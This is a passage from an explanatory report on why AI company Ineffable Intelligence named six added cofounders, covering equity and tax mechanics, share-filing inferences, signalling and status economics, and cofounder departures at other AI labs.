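But each employee can hold EMI options over only £250,000 of shares, valued on the day of the grant. If valuers had put the company at £5 million in December (an invented figure), £250,000 would have covered 5% of it. At a $4 billion valuation, with the ordinary shares discounted by 30%, it would cover about 0.01%. The relief is therefore almost useless to a senior recruit at a company worth billions, though it is generous to someone who joins when the company is worth very little. A second scheme, the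 Company Share Option Plan, has no limit on the company's assets but covers only £60,000 of shares per person.

Growth shares are another possibility. These are real shares, but they pay out only from the company's value above a set figure, called the hurdle. Charlton (2025), in *Understanding growth shares*, describes a company worth £9 million that issues growth shares with a £10 million hurdle. An employee who holds them gains nothing until the company is worth more than £10 million.

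At Ineffable, the hurdle might be $5.1 billion. If somebody later bought the company for $10.2 billion and it had issued no more shares, a recruit with 0.784% in growth shares would get 0.784% of the $5.1 billion above the hurdle, or $40 million. An early holder with the same percentage in ordinary shares would get $80 million. If the sale price were $5.1 billion, the early holder would get $40 million and the recruit nothing. A cofounder with growth shares would have no share in the value that existed before the grant, even though they are credited with starting the company.

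Because growth shares might never pay out, a company can value them low at first, which keeps the recruit's tax low. HMRC's valuers are wary of such low values. At a meeting recorded in HMRC's *Shares and Assets Valuation (SAV) Forum* (2025), an adviser asked whether a nominal value was unreasonable for growth shares. Steve Thomas, an assistant director at HMRC, replied that he didn't think a company could tell staff the shares were worth a pay cut and then tell HMRC they were worth a fraction of a penny. If The Next Web is right that researchers accept less cash to join Ineffable, their pay cuts would be evidence against a very low valuation of whatever shares they got.

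The last method, a section 431 election, changes when the tax falls due and on what value, but doesn't avoid it. The accounting firm RSM explains that shares in private companies often come with restrictions, such as limits on selling them, that lower their market value. Without an election, HMRC can tax part of the later growth as income when the restrictions end. To prevent this, the employee and employer can sign a joint election within 14 days of the employee getting the shares, under the rules in HMRC's *ERSM30450*. HMRC then ignores the restrictions and taxes the higher, unrestricted value at once, and any later growth comes under capital gains tax.

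In HMRC's example of the startup with an outside investor, the unrestricted value is 10% higher, at £7.70 a share instead of £7. With the same increase, the recruit in the table would pay tax on $30.8 million instead of $28 million, and the bill would rise to about $13.9 million. For a founder who has just bought shares for a few pounds, the election costs almost nothing and protects all later growth, so lawyers for new companies treat it as routine.

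The American counterpart is the 83(b) election. Someone who gets unvested stock can choose within 30 days to pay income tax on its current value instead of paying as it vests. American startups also commission independent estimates of what their ordinary shares are worth, called 409A valuations, so that they can set option prices no lower than that. If the price is too low, the employee can owe income tax as the options vest, plus a 20% penalty. Both sets of rules would apply to any of the six who pay US tax.

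### Shares that a cofounder can lose

Even a large early stake may be conditional. Investors don't want a founder to leave after six months and keep a third of the company, so they often ask founders to put shares they already own on a vesting schedule. The founder can usually vote all the shares from the start, but gives up the unvested ones on leaving. Vesting commonly takes four years for both founders and employees, often with nothing vesting in the first year.

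Suppose a cofounder's $40 million stake vests in equal monthly portions over four years, except that the first year's portion vests all at once at the end of that year. If they leave after 18 months, 18/48 of the stake has vested, so they keep $15 million and lose the rest. An employee with a grant of the same size on the same schedule would keep the same fraction. A cofounder who joined before the funding round might do better if the investors had agreed to count those earlier months towards vesting.

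A founder who leaves can also lose vested shares under a leaver clause. British companies usually distinguish a "good leaver", such as someone who dies or falls seriously ill, from a "bad leaver", such as someone the company dismisses for misconduct. Some contracts also treat anyone who resigns within a few years as a bad leaver. A good leaver typically keeps the vested shares or sells them at a fair price. Under a strict contract, a bad leaver has to sell all their shares back for what they paid, even vested ones. The accounting firm Gravita lists leaver clauses among the restrictions that most share awards carry.

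A cofounder with strict leaver terms who left Ineffable for a rival could therefore end up with less than an employee with lenient ones. Someone important enough to get the title may also be able to negotiate better leaver terms, but those terms have to be in the contract. Ineffable has not published its contracts with Silver or with any of the six.

These clauses also make it risky to pay tax early. The late recruit who made a section 431 election paid about $13.9 million in tax on the whole stake. If they left after 18 months, they would keep ordinary shares worth $10.5 million at the same 30% discount, and HMRC wouldn't refund the tax on the shares they lost. Few people would accept that, so a sensible adviser would recommend options or growth shares to someone who joined Ineffable after the round. If the six came late, they probably hold a different kind of equity from Silver's, even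 if their percentages are generous.

### What the share filings imply

The best public clues to who owns Ineffable come from Companies House. When a company issues new shares, it has a month to file a form giving their number, class and price, but not the buyers' names. CorpSignals' copy of the register from about June 2026 lists three of these filings, dated 12 March, 7 April and 8 May.

The May document probably relates to the seed round. It is dated 11 days after the announcement and has eight pages, while the other two have three each. The extra pages would make sense if the company had created a new class of shares for the investors and had to describe its rights.

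The two earlier filings are more relevant to the six, because the company may have issued shares to some of them in March or April. But the filings could equally be for Flying Fish. An early investor often pays first and gets its shares later, and GeekWire reported when the firm paid but not when it received shares. The price on each form would help show which explanation is right, because an investor would normally have paid much more per share than a recruit.

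CorpSignals also lists a single owner, a UK resident with 75% or more, who is presumably Silver. Companies report large holdings to the register in bands instead of exact percentages, and 75% or more is the top band. If Silver was still in that band after the round, and the band referred to his share of the company's value, the rest follows by subtraction:

100% − 75% − 21.6% = 3.4%

Everyone else would then have at most 3.4% of the issued shares, worth about $175 million at the round's price. That would have to include the shares of the six cofounders and any other staff, whatever Flying Fish bought with its first cheque and anything Rose kept. Even if the six split all of it equally, each would own less than 0.6%, worth about $29 million. That is a great deal of money, but it is hard to call it a founder's share when one person owns 75% of the company.

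There are good reasons to doubt the 75%. The ownership entry was about four months old when CorpSignals copied it, so it predates all three allotments. The round would have diluted every existing holder, so Silver would have needed 95.6% before it to have 75% afterwards. If he had exactly 75% just before the round, he would have 58.8% after it, and the other early holders would have 19.6%, worth $1 billion. The company would have to report his move to a lower ownership band, but it may do so late, and a commercial copy of the register may take even longer to show the change.

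Share classes also complicate the sum. On the register, a person's shareholding is measured by the face value of the shares, and votes are tested separately. CorpSignals doesn't specify whether its band refers to shares or votes. A founder whose shares carry ten votes each could control 75% of the votes with a much smaller part of the company's value.

Options matter most for the six because they don't count as issued shares until someone exercises them. Investors often set the price of a round as if the company had already issued a reserve of shares for its staff. If the $5.1 billion included such a reserve equal to 10% of the company, the investors' 21.6% of the total would be 24% of the issued shares. If Silver held 75% of the issued shares, only 1% would be left for everyone else. But the six could have options over much of the reserve, and the whole reserve would be worth $510 million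 at the round's price, before deducting what they must pay to exercise the options. The share register could therefore show the six with few or no shares even if several of them had large stakes through options.

Ineffable's first confirmation statement should give the number and class of any shares the six held in their own names at the date of the statement. A private company uses this annual filing to update its public list of shareholders. Rose registered the company on 19 November 2025, so the statement was due by 2 December 2026 at the latest. It won't cover the six's options or what they would lose by leaving.

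## Why would a title attract a researcher who could have more money?

Economists have two main explanations for why someone might accept less money for a job with a better title. In the signalling account, the title persuades other employers to offer the holder more money later. In the status account, the holder values ranking above other people. Either would fit The Next Web's remark that the title works as compensation, but they differ on what Ineffable gives up by granting the title and how many people can hold it before it stops being attractive.

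### What a title tells other employers

Waldman's *Job Assignments, Signalling, and Efficiency* (1984) analyses a labour market in which an employer learns how good its own workers are but other employers don't. Other employers can see what job a person holds, so they treat the job as a sign of ability.

*An exploration of the promotion signaling distortion* (Waldman and Zax, 2014) describes this process. Everyone starts in a low-level job. After a while each employer learns which of its workers are able and promotes them to a job where ability matters more. Rivals notice the promotions, infer that these workers are good and bid for them. The employer then has to give the promoted workers a large pay rise or lose them.

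An employer that foresees this will promote too few people. In an invented example, a researcher produces work worth $1 million a year in a junior job and would produce $1.1 million in a senior one. Rivals would pay $800,000 for someone with the junior title and $1 million for someone with the senior title, and her employer has to match them. The employer makes $200,000 a year from her work as a junior but would make only $100,000 if she were senior, so it doesn't promote her. Waldman found that this problem tends to be smaller where workers have more skills that are useful only to their own employer.

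A recruit might therefore accept $500,000 a year less from Ineffable because they expect the next employer to pay more for a cofounder. But if the title raises what rivals will offer, a rival can make that offer while the person still works at Ineffable, which must then match it or lose them. Unvested shares give Ineffable some protection, because a rival would have to replace what the person forfeits by leaving.

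This works only if rivals learn something new from the title. *The Signaling Role of Promotions* (DeVaro and Waldman, 2007) compares two workers in the same job, one with an MBA and one with only an undergraduate degree. Rival employers already think well of the worker with the MBA, so a promotion changes their opinion very little. They learn much more when the other worker is promoted, and they raise their offers accordingly. The current employer therefore needs a stronger reason to promote that worker and has to give a bigger pay rise when it does.

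They tested this on twenty years of personnel records for managers at one medium-sized financial firm. After allowing for supervisors' ratings, job level and length of service, they estimated that managers with a bachelor's degree were about 20% less likely to be promoted in the following year than those with a master's. They also estimated that the percentage pay rise on promotion was more than 70% larger for managers with a bachelor's, so if a manager with a master's got 5%, one with a bachelor's would get at least 8.5%. Both results fit the signalling account. The pay result didn't hold for people who had only finished high school, and in the version published in 2012 DeVaro and Waldman base their argument on the comparison between bachelor's and master's degrees. Managers at one financial firm are also very different from people who build AI systems, so the results may not apply to AI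 researchers.

Still, the same logic applies here. Oh is the researcher rivals would most obviously want, and they can read his *Nature* paper and look up his work on AlphaStar. They would hardly think more of him because Ineffable calls him a cofounder. But outsiders can't easily tell from a finished research project how much a programme manager like Apps contributed. Silver worked with him on AlphaStar and presumably does know. If the title is a signal, it should be worth most to the least famous of the six, which would help explain why a programme manager and a venture capitalist would want it.

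A title might also have some signalling value for a famous researcher. Waldman (2014), in *The Dual Avenues of Labor Market Signaling*, separates "academic" ability, which schooling reveals, from "productive" ability, which an employer discovers by watching someone work. By analogy, Oh's papers show that he can do research, and a senior position at a new company might show that he can also lead research. But employers in these models watch people for a while before promoting them, and Ineffable had not had long to watch anyone when the titles became public. Rivals who take the titles seriously are therefore mostly relying on what Silver already thought of these people.

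If employers can make counteroffers, a rival that outbids the current employer should worry about why that employer, who knows the worker better, didn't match the bid. Waldman and Zax show that rivals therefore offer no more than the least productive person with the same job would be worth to them. If rivals knew nothing about Ineffable's seven cofounders except their title, they would offer each of them no more than the weakest would be worth.

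### Rank in a company of 30

Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2007), in *Contests for Status*, define a person's status as the number of people in lower ranks minus the number in higher ranks. Colleagues of the same rank don't count. The table applies this score to an imaginary company of 30 people with two ranks, cofounders and everyone else.

| Number of founders or cofounders | Score of each | Score of everyone else | Total |
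|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | −1 | 29 − 29 = 0 |
| 7 | 23 | −7 | 161 − 161 = 0 |
| 8 | 22 | −8 | 176 − 176 = 0 |
| 15 | 15 | −15 | 225 − 225 = 0 |
| 30 | 0 | (nobody left) | 0 |

The total is always zero, so anyone who gains status takes it from somebody else. When the company goes from one founder to seven, each of the six new cofounders rises from −1 to 23, a combined gain of 144 points. The original founder and the 23 remaining employees lose 6 points each, which also comes to 144. An eighth cofounder would take one more point from each of the other 29 people, including the seven who already had the title.

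The gap between having the title and not having it, though, is 30 points in every row until everyone has it. A recruit who could work elsewhere compares a score of 23 or 22 with the status they would have there, so the title attracts them less as more people get it. An employee who means to stay compares 23 with −7, and wants the title as much as ever. A company that recruits with the title may therefore find that it works less and less well on outsiders while its own staff keep asking for it.

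Silver may not have given up any status. He is still chief executive, and if people treat that as a rank of its own, he keeps his 29 points, the six get 22 each and everyone else stays at −7. This is close to what Moldovanu and colleagues recommend to an employer who wants the most work out of people competing for rank. They prove that the top rank should always contain exactly one person. How finely to divide the rest depends on how talent is distributed. If outstanding talent is rare enough, everyone below the top person should share one rank.

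Their model is about getting effort from people already in a contest, and it sorts them by output. But Ineffable used the title on people it was recruiting or had recently recruited. The score also counts a receptionist and a leading scientist equally, which a leading scientist probably wouldn't do. Czarnecki may care very little about outranking two dozen engineers in London and a great deal about how his standing compares with that of former colleagues who have started companies. If so, what matters is how many cofounders there are across the whole field.

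### What happens when more people get the title

Title inflation means giving a title to more people than it used to imply, or giving less along with it. Moldovanu and colleagues mention a large bank, which may have one president, several executive vice-presidents, tens of senior vice-presidents and several hundred plain vice-presidents. They also mention feudal monarchs, who gave out titles of nobility that originally came with land and serfs but over time came with less and less property.

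Besley and Ghatak (2008), in *Status incentives*, treat a job title as a positional good, something people value because few others have it. Giving out one more title costs the employer nothing, but it lowers the value of all the others. In the simplest version of their model, a title's value falls in a straight line to zero as the share of people who hold it rises.

Suppose a title would be worth $100,000 to someone if almost nobody else at the company had it, and its value fell steadily to zero as the share of people holding it rose to half. In a company of 30, the title would be worth about $93,000 to a single founder, $53,000 to each of seven cofounders, and $20,000 to each of twelve. Going from seven cofounders to twelve would reduce the combined value of the titles from about $373,000 to $240,000.

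Inflation also makes a title less informative. Besley and Ghatak suppose that some fraction *a* of people are exceptional and always earn the title, while everyone else earns it with probability *e*. The chance that someone with the title is exceptional is then

*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *e*)

If one person in ten is exceptional, and all of them get the title along with one in ten of the others, someone with the title has a 53% chance of being exceptional. If half of the others get it, the chance drops to 18%. If all of them do, it is 10%, so an outsider learns nothing from seeing the title.

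An employer might welcome a title becoming common, since rivals would then pay less to poach the people who hold it. Waldman and Zax examined this by letting rivals see how many people a company had promoted. They found that a company could reduce rivals' bids somewhat by promoting more people, but never by enough to remove the distortion. If Ineffable made its cofounders cheaper to keep in this way, the title would also be worth less to them.

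If researchers value the title for its status, a company also has a reason to guard it. Besley and Ghatak point out that an employer who can create honours for free will be tempted to sell them until they are worthless, so organisations that use honours try to show that only deserving people get them. Ineffable's statement to Fortune that Silver doesn't consider Rose a cofounder is consistent with this, but the spokesperson may simply have been answering a reporter's question truthfully.

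### What people have given up, and for what

No study has measured how much pay an AI researcher would give up to be a cofounder. The closest evidence is about scientists who want to publish their work.

Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, surveyed 107 biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs. The best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, so comparing different people makes it look as though scientists give up no pay for the freedom to publish. Stern therefore compared the offers that each person had received. Of the 107 biologists, 66 had more than one research offer, and they had 166 offers between them.

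When he compared salaries across different people, jobs that allowed publishing paid about 3% more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But among offers made to the same person, these jobs paid roughly 25% less. The average salary offered was a little over $60,000, so taking a job that allowed publishing meant giving up roughly $15,000 a year.

The estimate is uncertain because only 123 of the offers had usable salary data. More than nine in ten offers allowed publishing, so the comparison probably depends on about a dozen jobs that didn't. When Stern left out universities and postdoctoral posts, the discount shrank and became only marginally significant.

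Publishing is also a poor stand-in for a title. It lets a scientist take part in a field and have other people build on the work, while the title "cofounder" provides neither by itself. Stern's biologists were also in their thirties and looking for their first permanent jobs. A 25% discount on a $4 million package would be $1 million a year, but his data don't show that someone already rich and well known would accept the same percentage.

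*The Price of Silence*, a later survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that they differed greatly in how much extra pay they would want in return for giving up publishing, and some wanted none. More able and better-trained scientists wanted more, which supports the idea that top researchers care about things other than money. Scientists who saw publishing mainly as a way to get their next job wanted less than those who saw it as a way to advance knowledge. If titles work similarly, a rival could more easily outbid Ineffable for someone who wanted "cofounder" on their CV to help their career than for someone who wanted the credit for its own sake.

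Michael Kosfeld and Susanne Neckermann's *Getting More Work for Nothing?* (2011) is the field experiment that comes closest to isolating status. They hired students to work on a database for an international charity and promised some of them a congratulatory card for the best performance. The card had no cash value, yet the students who could win it did about 12% more work on average than those who couldn't. So people will work harder for a symbolic reward, at least for a short time on a dull task. But the students had already taken the job and nobody asked them to accept lower pay for the chance of a card, so they faced a much smaller decision than a researcher choosing between two laboratories.

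In ordinary workplaces, employers can use titles to avoid paying overtime. US law requires them to pay many workers extra for overtime, but it exempts managers who earn more than a certain salary. Cohen, Gurun and Ozel (2023), in *Too Many Managers*, found that employers used managerial titles almost five times as often just above that threshold as just below it. One title was "Director of First Impression", for a job equivalent to a front desk clerk's. They estimate that a company saves about 13.5% of the cost of employing each such "manager", and CBS News' *Companies save billions of dollars by giving employees fake "manager" titles* puts the total saving at $4 billion a year.

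They found no sign that people with these titles later earned more or had better careers. This counts against the idea that a title by itself raises outside offers, although it makes sense if other employers can see that the job is really a clerk's. According to the signalling account, a title works only if employers give it sparingly, and these employers had a financial reason to give it to almost anyone.

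The overtime study is partly a bad guide to famous researchers, because employers used the trick more where workers had weaker alternatives. Cohen and colleagues found that even the same company did it more in states where it had more bargaining power. Oh and Espeholt could presumably find well-paid work at several other AI companies, so they wouldn't have to accept an empty title in place of pay. If they did accept one, they probably valued it.

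### Is a founding credit cheap?

Besley and Ghatak provide the best theoretical support for the view that a title can partly replace money. In their model, an employer rewards good work with a bonus, a title or both. If the employer can measure good work perfectly, the best bonus falls by 50 cents for every dollar that the title would be worth to its first holder, and people still work harder than before. The employer gains most from titles when good work is valuable but hard to measure. This fairly describes the work of a laboratory that has no product and is trying to discover something new.

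But the employer in the model gives the title only to people who have already done the work. A cofounder title comes near the beginning, and the company can't easily take it back, so the holder has no reason to work harder to get it. Any saving for Ineffable therefore has to come from lower pay, not from extra effort.

That saving comes with several drawbacks that don't appear in anyone's pay. The most direct is the effect on staff who didn't get the title. In the imaginary company of 30, their score drops from −1 to −7, and some of them may have started work before a cofounder did. Besley and Ghatak show that if missing out on a title hurts as much as getting it pleases, workers as a whole are worse off when the title exists. The employer in their model can ignore this, because its workers earn more than they could elsewhere and won't leave. But AI companies compete hard for research engineers,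 so Ineffable might have to pay its other staff more to keep them. Moldovanu and colleagues find something similar when they add money to their model, because the employer has to pay people in the lower rank enough to make up for their lower status.

No report describes resentment at Ineffable, and the problem is easy to exaggerate. A 26-year-old engineer may not mind that Oh outranks them. Someone who joined at about the same time as the six and had similar standing is the most likely to mind.

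A cofounder may also expect a say in how Silver runs the company, though none of the six was on its board in June. That may not matter if Silver consults them anyway, but if he overrules them on something important, a person who took the title seriously has more reason to feel misled than someone hired as "head of research engineering". And if one of them leaves, the press will report that a cofounder has quit, which sounds much worse to investors and recruits than losing a department head.

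The strongest reply is that the title may describe the job. According to Cohen and colleagues, people generally expect a manager to have more responsibility than other staff, such as overseeing budgets and schedules or influencing hiring and firing. The clerk with the grand title had no such responsibility, but Kahn reports that each of the six has a substantial area of work, from running reinforcement learning to raising money. If they also decide together what Ineffable should work on, they are doing much of what founders do, and their colleagues have less reason to resent the title.

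This reply works well against the charge that the six have empty titles, but it doesn't explain why the title had to be "cofounder". Ineffable could have called Oh its head of reinforcement learning and Czarnecki its chief scientist, with the same responsibilities. A cofounder can also claim a part in the company's beginnings. Oh would stop being head of reinforcement learning when he left, but he could call himself a cofounder of Ineffable for the rest of his career. This makes the title more attractive to a recruit than an ordinary senior job title, but it also means that Ineffable can't reuse the title when it needs to replace someone.

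## How do other AI companies use founding titles, and do the holders stay?

Seven cofounders is a fairly high number for an AI company, but Anthropic also has seven, and xAI had twelve. Ineffable's timing is more unusual, because most comparable companies had their cofounders at launch. Cofounders also leave often. By the end of July 2026, 16 of the 21 cofounders of xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab had left, though this is weak evidence about whether the title helps to keep people.

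### Cofounders at seven companies

Elon Musk launched xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in July 2023. Fortune (2023) counted 12 men on xAI's website, including Musk. Safe Superintelligence started in June 2024 with three founders, Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy (Hetzner, 2024). Murati announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. According to Contrary Research, a venture capital firm's research site, she had recruited her five cofounders by January.

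Three of the companies are newer than Ineffable or about the same age. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop, which aims to automate scientific experiments. ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* credits Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat with founding it and says they took Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le with them, so it has two cofounders, or four if Vinyals and Le are also cofounders. Thore Graepel, who helped build AlphaGo, launched Metis Reasoning in London in October. *Metis Reasoning* (Constantin, 2026) lists three other cofounders: a technology and biotech entrepreneur, a robotics expert and the head of AI at a consultancy.

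The last company is Recursive Superintelligence, which aims to build AI that improves its own code. In *Recursive Superintelligence*, GV, one of the company's investors, describes Richard Socher as chief executive and cofounder, which implies that there is at least one other founder.

| Company | Start | Cofounders, including the leader | All on board at launch? | Still there at the latest report |
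|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Launched July 2023 | 12 | Yes | 1 (March 2026) |
| Safe Superintelligence | Launched June 2024 | 3 | Yes | 2 (July 2026) |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Launched February 2025 | 6 | Yes | 2 (July 2026) |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Registered November 2025 | 7 | Unclear | 7 (September 2026) |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Raised $650 million in May 2026 | At least 2 | Unclear | Unclear |
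| Discovery Loop | Founders left Google in August 2026 | 2 or 4 | Yes | 2 or 4 (August 2026) |
| Metis Reasoning | Launched October 2026 | 4 | Yes | 4 (October 2026) |

In this table, only xAI has more cofounders than Ineffable. The comparison is rough because the table covers companies that reporters found interesting, and a laboratory with one quiet founder would be easy to miss.

Cofounders also make up different shares of the staff at these companies. At Metis, 4 people in a team of 12 are cofounders. Thinking Machines had about 30 researchers when it launched, so its 6 cofounders were roughly one in five, and Ineffable's 7 would be the same share of a staff of 35. At xAI, everyone on the initial staff seems to have received the title. Fortune (2024) described the engineer Kyle Kosic as one of its "first 11 employees", and later reports count 11 cofounders besides Musk. By Moldovanu and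 colleagues' measure of status, a title that everyone holds gives nobody any status inside the company, so any value the xAI title had for its holders must have come from how outsiders saw it or from later recruits not having it.

### When the word arrives after the person

At several of these companies, some people were there from the start, but the press began calling them cofounders only later. In July 2023 Fortune described Jimmy Ba, a University of Toronto academic, as one of xAI's best-known hires. When he left two and a half years later, every report of his departure called him a cofounder. Kosic, who had already left xAI, was called a "founding engineer" in 2024 and a cofounder in 2026.

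Thinking Machines is similar. Contrary Research writes that Murati had recruited "what would become the cofounders", and in January Fortune (2026) still wrote only that Andrew Tulloch "was considered one of the lab's cofounders". OpenAI's launch announcement in December 2015 called John Schulman and six others "founding members", and most reporters now call Schulman a cofounder of OpenAI. He is also one of the six at Thinking Machines. Metis's titles were clear on the first day, but Butcher (2026) still described Graepel's colleagues as part of a "founding team" in *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*.

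A late title is therefore fairly ordinary for the four people whom the press had linked to Ineffable by the end of April. But if Apps and Laterre joined in the summer, no other company in the table offers a clear precedent for calling them cofounders. The closest is Straubel's inclusion in the Tesla settlement.

Ineffable's six added cofounders changed their own profiles at about the same time, whereas reporters covering xAI seem to have shifted gradually from one founding title to another over several years.

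### Shengjia Zhao at Meta

The closest parallel to a late founding credit comes from inside a large company, Meta. On 30 June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told staff in a memo that he was bringing the company's AI work together in a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang. He listed eleven recruits, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI. He described Zhao's past work but did not call him a cofounder of the new unit or its chief scientist.

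On 25 July Zuckerberg announced on Threads, Meta's social network, that Zhao would be the lab's chief scientist. He wrote that Zhao "co-founded the new lab and has been our lead scientist from day one". He added that recruiting was going well, so Meta had decided to formalise Zhao's leadership role.

A month later the Financial Times reported, citing sources, that Zhao had threatened to quit within days of joining Meta and had signed paperwork to return to OpenAI. Meta made him chief scientist shortly afterwards.

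If the newspaper's account is right, Meta used a title to keep a researcher who was about to leave. That is better evidence for The Next Web's general argument than anything known about Ineffable, but it isn't conclusive. The newspaper's account and Zuckerberg's could both be true, because Zhao may have led the lab's science informally from the beginning and objected that his title didn't reflect it. The newspaper's account is also about the chief scientist job. Nobody has reported that Zhao asked for the founding credit, and Zuckerberg may have added it because it sounded generous.

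The credit was also odd. Meta Superintelligence Labs is a unit of a company that Zuckerberg and his friends started in 2004, so a cofounder of the lab owns no part of it as a founder, though he can hold Meta shares like any other senior employee. Calling someone a cofounder here is only a claim that he was there in the first weeks, and in Zhao's case that claim came 25 days after the memo. The gap at Ineffable was much longer, but the title could come with a share of the company the six are said to have founded.

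### Founding advisers, engineers and investors

Some companies give a weaker founding title to people who helped early on. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix started the French AI company Mistral in spring 2023. Mistral gave the title "co-founding advisor" to three early backers: Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve and Charles Gorintin, who had founded the health insurer Alan, and Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs.

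The title could come with valuable shares. In December 2023 the French press reported that O had paid about €176, through his consulting company, for a stake that was by then worth roughly €23 million. He had bought early, like an original founder. An adviser who joins in the first weeks can therefore make more from shares than a cofounder who joins after a large funding round.

Rose calls himself a "founding advisor" to Ineffable. That title may mean only that he advised the company when it was founded, whereas Mistral's "co-founding adviser" can imply a share of the credit for starting a company. By Mistral's usage, Rose would also have a good claim to the "co-", since he registered Ineffable and at first controlled it.

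Mistral's practice also shows that Ineffable could have given the six other titles. Ineffable could have called Oh a founding scientist, or kept the phrase "founding team" that Gorham's profile used in the spring. Either would have shown that they joined early without inviting the objection that none of the six had founded anything.

Even investors can have a founding title. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, described Google as a "founding investor" in Discovery Loop, according to ITPro. In phrases like this, "founding" mainly indicates when somebody got involved. Calling someone a "cofounder" is a stronger claim, because it means they helped found the company, which is why The Next Web could attack Ineffable's use of the word when nobody objects to "founding investor".

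### One title for everyone

Many AI laboratories give the rest of their researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff", whatever their rank. Dunham (2026), in *AI labs are giving everyone the same title*, reports that the number of people in the United States with this title has risen by almost 50% since 2023. The figure comes from Revelio Labs, which analyses job postings and LinkedIn profiles. The table gives Revelio's estimates of how common the title is at four laboratories.

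| Laboratory | Share of staff called "member of technical staff" |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 75% |
| Reflection | About 50% |
| Anthropic | 33% |
| OpenAI | 30% |

The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI may be lower because larger companies employ more people in sales, law and other non-technical work, not because more of their researchers have other titles.

The title is older than the AI companies. Oracle, AMD and AT&T also use it, usually with a rank in front, such as "senior" or "principal". The AI laboratories leave out the rank, and Caelan Wilkie-Rogers, an economic analyst at Revelio, found that they give the same title to people straight from internships and to people who were directors elsewhere.

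Wilkie-Rogers told Dunham he didn't know for certain why the laboratories do this, but he offered some guesses. A shared title may encourage people to think about the product instead of their own position. It also suits companies that want researchers to do engineering and engineers to do research, and it makes it harder for a rival's recruiter to work out what each person does.

That last guess fits Waldman's theory that promotions show rivals whom to poach. An employer that gives everybody the same title avoids the problem, because a rival who finds 500 members of technical staff on LinkedIn can't tell from their titles whom to call. Announcing six cofounders with a photograph gives rivals a short list of the people Silver values most.

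The flat title does not seem to make pay equal. From conversations with people at Anthropic, Wilkie-Rogers understands that its employees still have internal levels and pay bands. The company knows who is senior, and most colleagues presumably do too. The flat title is a disadvantage for employees who want outsiders to know as well, especially good engineers whose best work is secret and whose LinkedIn profiles look the same as a recent graduate's.

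A company can use both conventions. Thinking Machines has the highest share of members of technical staff in Revelio's figures, and it also had six cofounders. At a company with no visible "senior" or "principal" ranks, "cofounder" is one of the few titles from which an outsider can tell that somebody is important. This could make the title more attractive to recruits in AI than in industries where they could become vice-presidents instead. The explanation fits Ineffable less well, because its six added cofounders also have clearly separate jobs that they can describe to outsiders.

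### Sixteen departures

The table lists the cofounders who had left xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines by the end of July 2026.

| Company | Cofounder | Left | Next step or reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Kyle Kosic | April 2024 | OpenAI |
| xAI | Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | Later founded Math Inc., an AI mathematics company |
| xAI | Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | Started a venture capital firm |
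| xAI | Greg Yang | January 2026 | Lyme disease |
| xAI | Tony Wu | February 2026 | – |
| xAI | Jimmy Ba | February 2026 | Reported tension over model performance |
| xAI | Toby Pohlen, Zihang Dai | February or March 2026 | – |
| xAI | Guodong Zhang | March 2026 | – |
| xAI | Manuel Kroiss, Ross Nordeen | March 2026 | – |
| Safe Superintelligence | Daniel Gross | June 2025 | Meta |
| Thinking Machines | Andrew Tulloch | October 2025 | Meta |
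| Thinking Machines | Barret Zoph, Luke Metz | January 2026 | OpenAI |
| Thinking Machines | Lilian Weng | July 2026 | OpenAI |

Most of xAI's cofounders stayed for more than two years, but then eight of the eleven besides Musk left within three months. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) counted six of the original twelve gone on 11 February 2026. Fortune (2026) counted nine of the eleven gone by 16 March, and *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (The Next Web, 2026) reported the last two exits on 28 March.

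SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February, during the same months as these exits. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported that, on the day Zhang announced his exit, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Nolan wrote in February that the exact reasons for the exits were unclear. But when so many people leave at once, a shared cause is more likely than eight separate decisions about what a title was worth.

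Gross, Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, left for Meta on 29 June 2025. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says, "We have the compute, we have the team* reported that Sutskever replaced him and Levy became president. A year later, SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) recounted the company's history and mentioned no other founder's exit.

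Tulloch left Thinking Machines eight months after it launched. Metz and Zoph, the chief technology officer, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. *Wired* reported that the split with Zoph was not amicable, according to Storyboard18's *Mira Murati’s thinking machines loses co-founders as senior leaders return to OpenAI*. *Fortune* named three others who left at about the same time, none of them among the six cofounders.

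Lilian Weng, a cofounder of Thinking Machines, left the company and rejoined OpenAI within days. At the end of July, she told colleagues that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any time in her life. Constantin (2026), in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*, quotes her as writing that the stress and workload had gone "beyond what my health can sustain physically". OpenAI confirmed almost immediately that she would work on using AI to build better AI.

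Weng's illness was not necessarily an excuse. She had also written that she hoped her next job would not be a cofounder's, according to Huxiu's *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI* (2026). The article's explanation is that she wanted to give up a role with unlimited responsibilities, not research. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) similarly reported that she wanted a more focused position.

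This fits poorly with the idea that the title is a token gift. For Weng it came with a burden, and she preferred a job at a rival without it. Some of Ineffable's six may come to feel the same way if they have the responsibilities of founders. Otherwise, they avoid the burden, but The Next Web has a stronger case that the title is mostly decoration.

### Does the title keep people?

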